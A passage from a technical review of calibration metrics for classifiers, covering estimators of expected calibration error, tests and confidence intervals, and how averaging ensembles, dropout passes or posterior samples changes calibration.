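Only the overconfidence in the top bin can be distinguished from chance. The weighted total falls from 0.00179 to 0.00126, and its square root from 4.2% to 3.6%.

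*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that the number of test items needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins B without the correction, and to √B with it. The result assumes that no bin is nearly empty. The correction does not address cancellation, and the corrected total can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Of the two estimators they recommend, Roelofs and colleagues found the corrected one better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep better for miscalibrated ones.

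Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which are harder to correct. The usual method treats each bin's observed accuracy as the true one, simulates new accuracies around it, and subtracts the amount by which the simulated ECE exceeds the observed one. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with an integral, which is faster. Both versions correct too little for a well-calibrated model, because the observed gaps they start from already contain chance error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the correction removes √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the floor, so the earlier 3.9% would fall to 2.3% instead of zero.

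### Kernel and smoothed estimators

Kernel estimators do not use bins. To estimate the accuracy at one item's confidence, they average the outcomes of all the other items, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width. The method works if accuracy changes little over one bandwidth. Noise in the estimated accuracy still inflates the score, as it does with bins.

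Smooth ECE is a variant that uses residuals. An item's residual is 1 minus its confidence if the prediction is right, and 0 minus its confidence if it is wrong. Smooth ECE spreads each residual over nearby confidences, adds up the residuals at each confidence, and averages the absolute values of these sums. The bandwidth, which controls how far each residual spreads, is set automatically to the value at which it equals the score.

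### V-ECE

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of ECE is unbiased, even for a two-class model that always gives 0.5. If class 1 has true frequency θ, the model's ECE is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at 0.5. The expected value of any score computed from n labels is a polynomial in θ, which has no corners, so it cannot equal the ECE for every θ. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a stronger result that for every estimator of the squared error and every size of test set, some distribution of data makes the estimate wrong by a fixed amount on average. This happens when a model's accuracy jumps erratically between neighbouring confidences. Every remedy has to assume that there are no such jumps or accept that it may miss the errors they cause.

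V-ECE accepts underestimates in exchange for not overestimating. For ordinary ECE the procedure is:

1. Split the test items into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a recalibration function, which predicts the true accuracy from the model's confidence.
3. For each item in the fifth part, check whether the function puts accuracy above or below the confidence. Keep the item's residual in the first case and reverse its sign in the second.
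4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, and average all the results. If the average is negative, report 0.

Suppose predictions at confidence 0.90 are right 85% of the time, so their residuals average −0.05. If the fitted function correctly puts accuracy below 0.90, the residuals' signs are reversed and they average +0.05, the true gap. If it wrongly puts accuracy above 0.90, the signs stay the same and the average is −0.05. A bad function can therefore only lower the expected result, at least before step 4 replaces negative averages with 0. The function only has to get the direction of the gap right, and it is likely to get this wrong only where the gap is small and the mistake has little effect. Fitting on separate items matters because a function fitted to an item's own label could match its chance error.

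To test the estimators, Berta and colleagues took 176 two-class classifiers of tabular data, fitted a separate model of how often each was right at each probability, treated that model as the truth and drew new labels from it. The test sets had between about 950 and 9,600 items. These are the results for the absolute error:

| Estimator | Total error, as a share of total true ECE | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Share of estimates that were too high | Rank correlation with the truth |
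|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| 15 equal-count bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Kernel | 88% | 2.20 | 97% | 0.59 |
| V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |

V-ECE cut the error of ordinary binned ECE by about a third. For squared error, V-ECE and the debiased score, which uses a simple subtraction, both had a total error of 25%, against 77% for equal-width bins.

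The last column measures how well each score ordered the eight classifiers trained on the same dataset, and plain equal-width bins did better than V-ECE. An inflation shared by all eight doesn't change their order, so the best estimator of a model's ECE isn't necessarily the best one for ranking models. With more than two classes, and the error measured over all class probabilities, V-ECE had both the lowest total error (26%, against 111% for the kernel estimator) and the highest rank correlation (0.89, against 0.73).

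None of these classifiers averaged predictions over weight samples, and many of the two-class ones were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 1.2%. The method applies to averaged predictions without changes if one treats "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator needs no bins, bandwidth or fitted function. Sort the items by confidence, multiply each residual by the next one in the list, and add up the products:

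rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ residualᵢ × residualᵢ₊₁

Two neighbouring predictions have almost the same confidence, but chance affects their outcomes independently. If predictions at confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time, each residual averages −0.1, and the product of two independent residuals averages 0.01, the square of the gap. The method therefore estimates the squared calibration error, and its average is exactly 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Binned squared error averages more than 0 even for such a model. Chatterjee and Barber calculate an average of about K/(6n) for two classes, evenly spread probabilities, K equal-width bins and n predictions.

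On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of test items and V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. Using rankECE therefore means assuming that V is small compared with n. The basic version also requires that no two items have the same confidence.

In simulations, rankECE approached the true calibration error quickly, even when the gap between confidence and accuracy oscillated. The score computed with ten bins missed much of the oscillation, and the score with n/20 bins stayed too high however large the test set was. Results were similar for four pretrained networks that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, where the reference was a debiased score on 50,000 reviews.

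These comparisons average over 100 repetitions, so they show bias but not the error in a single result, which can be large. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 and 1,000 test items, the standard deviation is 0.16/√1,000, or about 0.0051, for rankECE and about 0.0009 for the debiased score with 15 bins. After taking square roots, a chance result of one standard deviation looks like an error of 7 points with rankECE and 3 points with the debiased score. On test sets of this size, rankECE seems worth the extra noise only if there is reason to suspect gaps that bins would hide.

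### Testing for perfect calibration

A test can check whether a perfectly calibrated model could have produced the observed ECE. The most direct test simulates such a model by keeping the real model's confidences and marking each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, then computes the ECE. It repeats this 1,000 times and rejects perfect calibration if the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. This assumes only that the test items are independent. Comparing the raw ECE with zero would not work, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that tests based on the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often.

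Chatterjee and Barber's test avoids simulation. It divides rankECE by the standard deviation it would have under perfect calibration and rejects calibration if the result is above 1.645. In their experiments, the test was about as powerful as the best kernel-based test and ran far faster.

Binned tests still require choosing the number of bins. Kipnis derives the largest number of bins at which a test can detect an error of size ε. This limit is proportional to n²ε⁴, where n is the number of items. In his example with 5,000 items, an error of 0.127 and a combined rate of false alarms and misses of 10%, the limit is 303 bins. For an error half as large, the limit would be 18 bins. The formula applies to models that predict a continuous quantity, so for classifiers it is only a guide to how quickly small errors become undetectable.

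A model can pass a calibration test and still be poorly calibrated, because a test on a small dataset can miss a large error. With enough data, a test will also reject a model for an error too small to matter. *T-Cal* (2022) compared test results with debiased calibration errors for corrected models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and found no clear relation between the two. An interval for the calibration error is more useful than a test because it also gives the size of the error.

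### Confidence intervals

Intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws n test items with replacement, recomputes the ECE, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the values. This works badly for ECE because resampling adds more chance gaps to those already in the test sample. For the perfectly calibrated model that scores 3.9% on 1,000 items, the resampled scores average about 5.5%, and the interval has no chance of including the true value of 0. Simulations in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) confirm that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the true error is small.

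Their alternative starts from a debiased squared error. The difficulty is that its precision depends on whether the model is calibrated. If a gap is 0.1 and we measure it as 0.11, its square is off by 0.0021. If the gap is 0 and we measure it as 0.01, the square is off by only 0.0001. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the two cases separately:

1. Compute the debiased squared error, and replace it with 0 if it is negative.
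2. Estimate its standard error from the gaps and the variance of the residuals in each bin.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors up and down for a 95% interval, with an adjustment to the lower end if it would come close to 0 or fall below it.
4. Include 0 itself only if the estimate is below a threshold that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed 5% of the time.
5. Take square roots to return to the scale of the confidences.

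For the example with 1,000 images and a debiased error of 3.6%, this gives an interval from just above 0 to about 5.4%. Five bins are too few for the method, whose guarantee requires many bins with many items in each. The method also assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that confidences cover the whole range. A network with 92% of its predictions in the top bin hardly meets the last condition.

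Two models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same hard images, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information. A better method is to resample the items, keeping both models' predictions for each one, and compute the two debiased scores and their difference in every resample. The spread of these differences is more reliable than their centre, which is still affected by the extra randomness from resampling, so the interval should be centred on the difference in the original data. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) resamples in a similar way to compare smooth ECE on a whole test set with smooth ECE on its worst-calibrated part. All such intervals treat the models as fixed, so they omit the variation that a new training run or a new set of weight samples would add.

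The signed gap, the log loss and the Brier score are much easier to compare between models. Each is a plain average over items, so sampling noise does not raise it on average, and the standard error of a difference is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √n. If two models are each right on 80% of 1,000 images, exactly one is right on 10% of the images, and their confidences are similar, the 95% interval for the difference in signed gap is about ±2 points. Treating the results as coming from separate test sets would widen it to ±3.5 points.

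## Why averaging over samples changes calibration

Averaging over weight samples never raises a classifier's mean confidence above the average for the individual samples, and it usually raises accuracy. Both effects increase the signed gap (accuracy minus mean confidence). This improves calibration if the samples are overconfident, as large networks tend to be. If the samples are calibrated or underconfident, the average is usually worse calibrated than the individual samples.

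### Lower confidence, higher accuracy

The effect on confidence is pure arithmetic. For any input, take the class with the highest average probability. Each sample gives that class some probability, which cannot exceed the highest probability that the same sample gives to any class. Averaging over the T samples gives

maxₖ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(k) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ maxₖ pₜ(k).

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the mean confidence of the samples. They are equal only if all the samples share a top class. If two samples assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the same class, both sides equal 0.8. If the 0.9 is for class A and the 0.7 is for class B, as in the earlier two-pass example, the right side is still 0.8, but the left side is only 0.6.

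Accuracy comes with no such guarantee, but averaging tends to raise it when the samples make different mistakes, because the others can outvote a sample that is wrong. Suppose three weight samples sort images into two classes, always with confidence 0.8. Each is right on 80% of the images, and their mistakes are independent. Every sample is perfectly calibrated, but the average is not:

| Predictions | Share of images | Confidence of the average | Accuracy of the average |
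|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |

Overall, the averaged prediction is correct on 89.6% of the images, with a mean confidence of 70.4%. The signed gap has risen from 0 to 19.2 points, half because accuracy rose and half because confidence fell.

Now suppose the three samples always have a confidence of 1.0, so each is overconfident by 20 points. Their average has a mean confidence of 84%, a signed gap of +5.6 points, and an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 20% for each sample. Real weight samples share many of their mistakes, so averaging usually changes calibration less than this.

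### The deviation score

For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive an exact formula for the effect of averaging. Let Y be 1 or 0 and let p be the model's probability that Y is 1. Their score is

deviation = mean of (Y − p)² − mean of p(1 − p).

The first term is the model's squared error. The second is the squared error the model would have if its probabilities were right. A positive score therefore indicates overconfidence, a negative score indicates underconfidence, and a calibrated model scores 0.

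For one input, let p̄ be the mean of the T sampled probabilities and v their variance around it. The samples' average squared error is larger than that of the averaged prediction by exactly v:

(1/T) Σₜ (Y − pₜ)² = (Y − p̄)² + v

The second term of the score is smaller for the samples by the same amount:

(1/T) Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = p̄(1 − p̄) − v

Subtracting one line from the other and averaging over all inputs gives

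deviation of the average = mean deviation of the samples − 2 × mean of v.

The variance v counts twice because disagreement between passes both reduces the squared error of their average and moves the averaged probabilities closer to 0.5. If two passes give 0.9 and 0.3, v is 0.09, so averaging lowers that input's contribution by 0.18.

The score simplifies to the mean of (2c − 1)(c − r), where c is the confidence and r is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This is the signed gap with its sign reversed and more weight on confident predictions. A nonzero score shows that a model is not calibrated, but a score of 0 does not prove that it is, because overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. If two calibrated samples assign different probabilities on some share of the inputs, their average has a negative score and so is not calibrated. This holds even if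 the samples always predict the same class and averaging therefore leaves accuracy and mean confidence unchanged.

An example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, shows where the calibration goes. Two models each give class 1 a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common:

| First model | Second model | Average | True frequency of class 1 |
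|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Averaging the probabilities from two calibrated models can produce a miscalibrated prediction. Suppose that when the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, the true frequency of class 1 is 0.5 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so it is 0.75 overall. When both models give 0.75, however, class 1 is certain, but the average is still 0.75. Two separate pieces of evidence that agree are stronger than either alone, but the mean of two probabilities can't exceed the larger one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that averaging preserves calibration only if the average keeps all the information about the label contained in the separate probabilities.

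Statisticians who combine forecasts knew this well before deep ensembles existed. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ is always too close to the overall base rate. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same factor of two for a family of scoring rules, and traces the finding that such averages are underconfident to work from 2004.

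The formula also shows that an average stays overconfident when v is small relative to the samples' mean deviation. If the mean deviation is 0.10 and v averages 0.02, the average still has a deviation of 0.06. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the same outcome for experts who are overconfident and think alike.

### Calibrated members and a more accurate ensemble

Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. They start from a weak condition, which they call global top-label calibration: over the whole test set, mean confidence equals accuracy, so the signed gap is zero. Their first proposition is that if every member of an ensemble meets this condition, and the ensemble does too, then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. The proof takes one line:

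ensemble accuracy = ensemble confidence ≤ mean member confidence = mean member accuracy

People build ensembles largely to gain accuracy, so in practice the ensemble and its members can't both be calibrated. If the members are calibrated overall and the ensemble is 5 points more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 5 points.

Another proposition shows that averaging does preserve agreement between each class's mean predicted probability and its frequency. If 10% of the images are cats and every member gives cat a mean probability of 10%, the ensemble does too. The result does not extend to the top predicted class, because the ensemble's confidence also depends on the probabilities that members give to classes they did not predict, and top-label calibration does not constrain those.

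Wu and Gales use simulated data to show that calibrated members can form a clearly miscalibrated ensemble. They gave a million inputs random true probabilities for four classes and built ten members. Each member paired the inputs at random and gave both inputs in a pair the average of their true probabilities, which makes it calibrated by construction. Half of the ensemble's prediction for an input therefore comes from its random partners, whose probabilities average roughly 0.25 per class over the ten members. If an input's top class has a true probability of 0.65, the ensemble gives that class only about 0.45. The ensemble separates the inputs much better than any one member, but its probabilities are about halfway between the truth and the base rate.

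### The effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set. They averaged the networks as they were, then calibrated each one by temperature scaling and averaged them again:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
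| Single networks, calibrated first | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |

Calibrating the members first can change which class the ensemble predicts (*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, 2025), but here the accuracy was 78.4% either way.

Rahaman and Thiery describe the ensemble as extremely underconfident, so it is plausible that its confidence is below its accuracy in every bin. If so, the ECE of 13.2 points equals accuracy minus mean confidence, and the ensemble's mean confidence is 78.4 − 13.2 = 65.2%. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, from 70.8% for the calibrated networks. If those networks' mean confidence matched their accuracy, mean confidence fell by the other 5.6 points. Their own ECE of 2.1% allows a difference of up to 2.1 points either way, so the fall could be anything from 3.5 to 7.7 points.

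Averaging probably made the ensemble of uncalibrated networks underconfident too. The single networks had a mean confidence of at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, and averaging cannot raise it. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall, so if its ECE of 5.9% lies all in one direction, it was underconfident. Accuracy minus confidence would then have gone from −9.8 to +5.9 points, and calibration would have improved only because the new gap was smaller.

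Both ensembles had a much better log loss and Brier score than their members. Even the ensemble with an ECE of 13.2% gave better probabilities overall than the calibrated single networks. Its main fault is systematic underconfidence, which recalibrating the averaged prediction can largely remove.

Wu and Gales tested several architectures without calibrating the members first:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
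|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.31% | 80.11% | 2.09% | 9.18% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.92% | 96.19% | 2.99% | 0.55% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.12% | 49.20% | 2.86% | 11.55% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 76.00% | 81.32% | 11.72% | 2.54% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.06% | 83.45% | 4.76% | 3.22% |

LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, starts out nearly calibrated, and averaging makes its ECE about four times as high. The modern networks start out overconfident, and averaging improves their calibration. An experiment that used only modern networks with ordinary training would have suggested that ensembles are inherently calibrated, and Rahaman and Thiery think this is how the belief arose.

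### Mixup and other soft labels

Some training methods already reduce a network's confidence. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Few of the training labels are fully certain, and the network's confidence on ordinary test images tends to be too low. Averaging over samples then lowers that confidence further.

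Rahaman and Thiery found this for two ways of sampling weights, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which draws weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights that a network passes through late in training. They trained with mixup on the full datasets and compared twenty single samples with their average:

| Method and dataset | ECE of single samples | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG, CIFAR-10 | 3.17% | 4.36% |
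| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-10 | 6.55% | 7.59% |
| SWAG, CIFAR-100 | 3.34% | 5.49% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-100 | 4.92% | 9.05% |

The pattern is even clearer with little training data. When trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single network had an ECE of 20.7% without mixup and 7.0% with it. An ensemble of thirty mixup networks had an ECE of 13.9%, even though it was about four percentage points more accurate than a single mixup network and had a lower log loss.

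Later in 2020, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues examined which kinds of data augmentation make ensembles worse calibrated in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They attribute the harm to soft labels, which lower a network's confidence. This can correct overconfidence in a single network, but averaging over an ensemble already lowers confidence where its members disagree, so soft labels correct for overconfidence a second time. Label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability from the true class to the others, also made ensembles worse calibrated, especially when it moved 20% or more.

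AugMix is a useful contrast because it mixes several distorted versions of one image and leaves the label alone. These are the results for ensembles of four wide ResNets:

| Training method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | 6.15% | 9.42% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 1.92% | 5.22% |
| AugMix | 0.59% | 5.13% |

The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 column well but the CIFAR-100 column less well, since AugMix more than doubled the ECE there without softening any labels. Part of that increase may come from the rise in accuracy from 82.7% to 84.2%.

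Wen and colleagues propose class-adjusted mixup as the remedy. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for each class on held-out images and applies mixup only to the classes where the model is overconfident. It worked better on BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive ensemble whose four members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE from 2.8% to 9.7%, and the adjusted version lowered it to 2.3%. On ImageNet, mixup did negligible harm, raising the ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%.

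### When the prior and the likelihood are right

Rahaman and Thiery extend their conclusion to sampling-based Bayesian methods, which make every prediction by averaging. The deviation formula applies to these methods, but the underconfidence result assumes that the individual samples are calibrated, which they are not if the Bayesian model is correct.

Suppose the true weights really are a random draw from the prior, and the labels are random draws from the likelihood given those weights. Then the full posterior average, m = p(Y = 1 | x, D), is the true probability of class 1 given the input x and the training data D. Among all cases with m = 0.7, class 1 occurs 70% of the time. In symbols,

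E[Y | m] = E[ E[Y | x, D] | m ] = E[m | m] = m.

True conditional probabilities are calibrated by construction, whatever information they are conditioned on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also use this fact in their analysis of boosting.

A calibrated average has a deviation of 0, so the formula gives

mean deviation of the samples = 2 × mean of v.

In a correct model, then, single posterior samples are overconfident by exactly the amount that averaging removes. (With a finite number of samples, a fraction 1/T of it remains.)

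Suppose two sets of weights are equally probable after training, one of them is the true set, and they give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for some input. A is then correct with probability 0.6, which is also the averaged prediction. A single sample predicts A with confidence 0.9 half the time and is right in 60% of those cases. The other half of the time, it predicts B with confidence 0.7 and is right in 40% of cases. A single sample therefore has a mean confidence of 0.8 but an accuracy of 0.5, whereas the averaged prediction has a confidence and an accuracy of 0.6.

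Averaging therefore produces underconfidence only when disagreement among the samples lowers confidence by more than the samples were overconfident, for instance because mixup or temperature scaling has already reduced their confidence. Rahaman and Thiery suspect that a related mechanism explains why cold posteriors, which are more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes, often predict better.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the problems that the prior could generate. CIFAR-100 is just one problem, and a convenient prior over weights may describe it badly. The guarantee also requires samples from the true posterior, and the spread of Monte Carlo dropout samples can be very different from the posterior's.

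Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a network with one linear layer of K units and dropout rate d. When the network learns to predict a number whose average in the training data is ȳ, the variance of its output across random passes is

K d(1 − d) ȳ² / (K(1 − d) + d)².

The formula for the dropout variance includes neither the amount of training data nor the noise in it. With 500 units and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. Networks trained on 3,200 examples with a noise variance of 1 came close to these values, with 0.058 and 0.214. With a vague prior and a known noise variance, the Bayesian posterior variance for the average would be 1/3,200, or about 0.0003. This is less than a hundredth of either dropout variance, and it would keep shrinking with more data. In experiments with larger non-linear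 networks, the spread again depended on the dropout rate.

Averaging dropout passes can lower a network's confidence too little or too much. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) tested dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.4 on networks that label the points of a 3D scan. The networks were overconfident at low rates and underconfident at high ones.

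### Dropout off, one random pass and averaged passes

The inequality for confidence relates the averaged prediction to the random passes that go into it. Most users want to compare the averaged prediction with the single prediction the same network makes when dropout is off, which the inequality does not cover. That single prediction can be more or less confident than the averaged one.

The deepfake detectors of Gardoș allow all three comparisons. The accuracies and the results for the second network add to the ECE figures given earlier:

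| Network | Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Dropout off | 93.0% | 0.138 | 0.041 |
| ResNet-18 | One random pass | 95.3% | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-18 | Average of 20 passes | 92.7% | 0.139 | 0.043 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Dropout off | 97.0% | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | One random pass | 98.7% | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Average of 20 passes | 96.5% | 0.072 | 0.014 |

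For both networks, the averaged prediction behaves almost exactly like the prediction with dropout off. There was little overconfidence for averaging to remove. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfident bins can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, which is 0.07 for ResNet-18 with dropout off. At least about half of its ECE of 0.138 must therefore come from underconfident bins.

A single pass was more accurate than the average of 20, which is strange because averaging normally helps. For ResNet-18, the difference is 16 images out of 600. A lucky pass or a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real advantage of single passes.

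*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the opposite result for networks that mark a region in an image pixel by pixel. ECE was 0.245 for a single pass without sampling and 0.038 for averaged dropout passes. The paper attributes the higher error to probabilities close to 0 or 1, which averaging moderates. Averaging over altered copies of the input image brought comparable improvements, so the benefit doesn't depend on a distribution over weights. The 101-layer network that Laves and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 falls between these cases because it was so overconfident that averaging removed only a small part of the error.

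### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Some ensembles average the logits before applying the softmax, which gives different confidences than averaging the probabilities from the same samples. Suppose a class has probability 0.99 under one sample and 0.6 under another. The mean probability is 0.795. With two classes, the differences in logits are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Their mean is 2.50, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92.

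*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) explains that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Averaging the logits also takes a root of the product, so here the odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 become √(99 × 1.5), or about 12 to 1. With two samples and two classes, averaging logits never gives a lower confidence than averaging probabilities.

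The higher confidence from averaging logits makes sense when the ensemble members have separate evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two calibrated experts, one of whom reports 99.9% and the other 50%. The first must have very strong evidence and the second has none, so the 97% from averaging logits is more sensible than the 75% from averaging probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested such a case, with some networks processing only the sound of a video clip and others only the picture. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities came in between. These accuracy results don't show which method is best calibrated.

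Weight samples from one posterior all come from the same training data, and each represents one possibility for the weights, so they are not experts of this kind. The Bayesian integral averages probabilities, so averaging logits estimates a different quantity. In the example with two equally probable sets of weights, A is correct 60% of the time, but averaging the logits gives A a probability of 0.66, which is overconfident.

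Averaging logits lets one extreme sample outweigh many moderate ones. In a two-class problem, suppose nine passes give class A a probability of 0.3 and a tenth gives it 0.9999. Averaging the probabilities predicts class B with confidence 0.63, but averaging the logits predicts class A with confidence 0.54.

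## How the number of samples affects calibration

Averaging more weight samples brings a prediction closer to the average over infinitely many, but it doesn't improve the calibration of that limit. *NeuroPareto* (2026) bounds the ECE of Monte Carlo dropout with temperature scaling, using a separate term for each source of error. One term shrinks with more forward passes, and another with more held-out data for fitting the temperature. The last term is the mismatch between the dropout distribution and the true posterior, which more passes can't reduce.

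With few samples, predictions are more confident than they would be in the limit of infinitely many samples. Adding samples therefore tends to improve calibration if the limiting predictions are calibrated or overconfident, and can worsen it if they are underconfident.

### Why the excess confidence shrinks as 1/T

Averaging lowers the two-class deviation score, which is positive for overconfidence, by twice the variance of the sampled probabilities around their own mean. Let V be the variance between samples over unlimited draws, averaged over all inputs. A set of T independent draws lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so its variance is on average only (1 − 1/T)V. The expected score is then

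deviation with T samples = deviation of one sample − 2V(1 − 1/T).

As T grows, the right side approaches the deviation of one sample minus 2V, which is the score of the limit. Substituting this gives

deviation with T samples = deviation of the limit + 2V/T.

If V is 0.02, the excess is 0.04 for one sample, 0.004 for 10 and 0.0004 for 100. For predictions with confidence near 0.9, a deviation of 0.04 means about five percentage points of overconfidence, so ten samples leave an excess of about half a point. A standard deep ensemble of five networks removes 80% of the single-sample excess.

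The formula assumes independent draws. Some samplers move through the space of weights in small steps, so each draw resembles the one before. 100 such draws may provide only as much information as 10 independent ones.

Now suppose V is still 0.02 but the limit is underconfident, with a deviation of −0.01:

| T | Excess, 2V/T | Deviation | Squared error above its limit, V/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.02 |
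| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −0.006 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | −0.0096 | 0.0002 |

With four samples, calibration looks perfect by this score, but only because the sampling error happens to cancel the underconfidence the model would have with infinitely many samples. The squared error keeps falling with more samples, so the probabilities are still improving.

### Ensembles of 1 to 15 networks

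Rahaman and Thiery's results for several ensemble sizes show the same pattern. The networks are the ones described earlier, which were trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and were underconfident even before averaging. The curves in the table below have the form a + b/T, with a and b chosen to match the results for 1 and 15 networks, so only the rows for 4 and 8 networks test the curves.

| Networks | ECE | 1/T curve | Brier score | 1/T curve |
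|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.31% | 7.31% | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 12.37% | 12.58% | 0.440 | 0.438 |
| 8 | 13.44% | 13.46% | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| 15 | 13.87% | 13.87% | 0.432 | 0.432 |

The curves also predict an ECE of 14.1% and a Brier score of 0.431 for 30 networks. The published figures are 13.9% and 0.431.

The Brier score should follow such a curve, because its expected excess is the between-network variance, summed over the classes, divided by T. The derivation doesn't apply to ECE, which is a different quantity from the deviation score, but there is a plausible reason for the good fit. If a model is underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence. Extra samples change accuracy and mean confidence mainly on inputs where two classes nearly tie. The share of such inputs and the typical size of the change both shrink roughly as 1/√T, so their product shrinks as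 1/T. This argument fails if some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because the absolute gaps can then move in opposite directions.

Most of the rise in ECE came from better classification. An ensemble of 30 networks was 4.2 points more accurate than a single network, while ECE rose by about 6.9 points. If the networks were underconfident throughout, lower confidence accounts for the other 2.7 points. Someone who chose the ensemble size by ECE would pick a single network and lose the extra accuracy. After Rahaman and Thiery rescaled the averaged confidences, ECE was 3.4% with 4 networks, 3.0% with 8 and 3.2% with 15, so the apparent advantage of small ensembles disappeared.

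*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that the expected Brier score and log loss never get worse as an ensemble grows. The average of T + 1 predictions is also the average of the T + 1 averages that leave one prediction out. For a convex loss, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so going from T to T + 1 samples cannot raise the expected loss. Classification error is not convex, and ECE is not a loss on single predictions, so neither has this guarantee.

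A small dropout network that distinguishes melanomas from a benign skin growth illustrates the difference. Over 500 repetitions, the mean log loss fell steadily with more passes, but accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on images where the limiting prediction was right and fell on those where it was wrong. It fell on the latter because the network sometimes got them right by chance with one or two passes, and this happened less often with more passes.

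### ECE with different numbers of dropout passes

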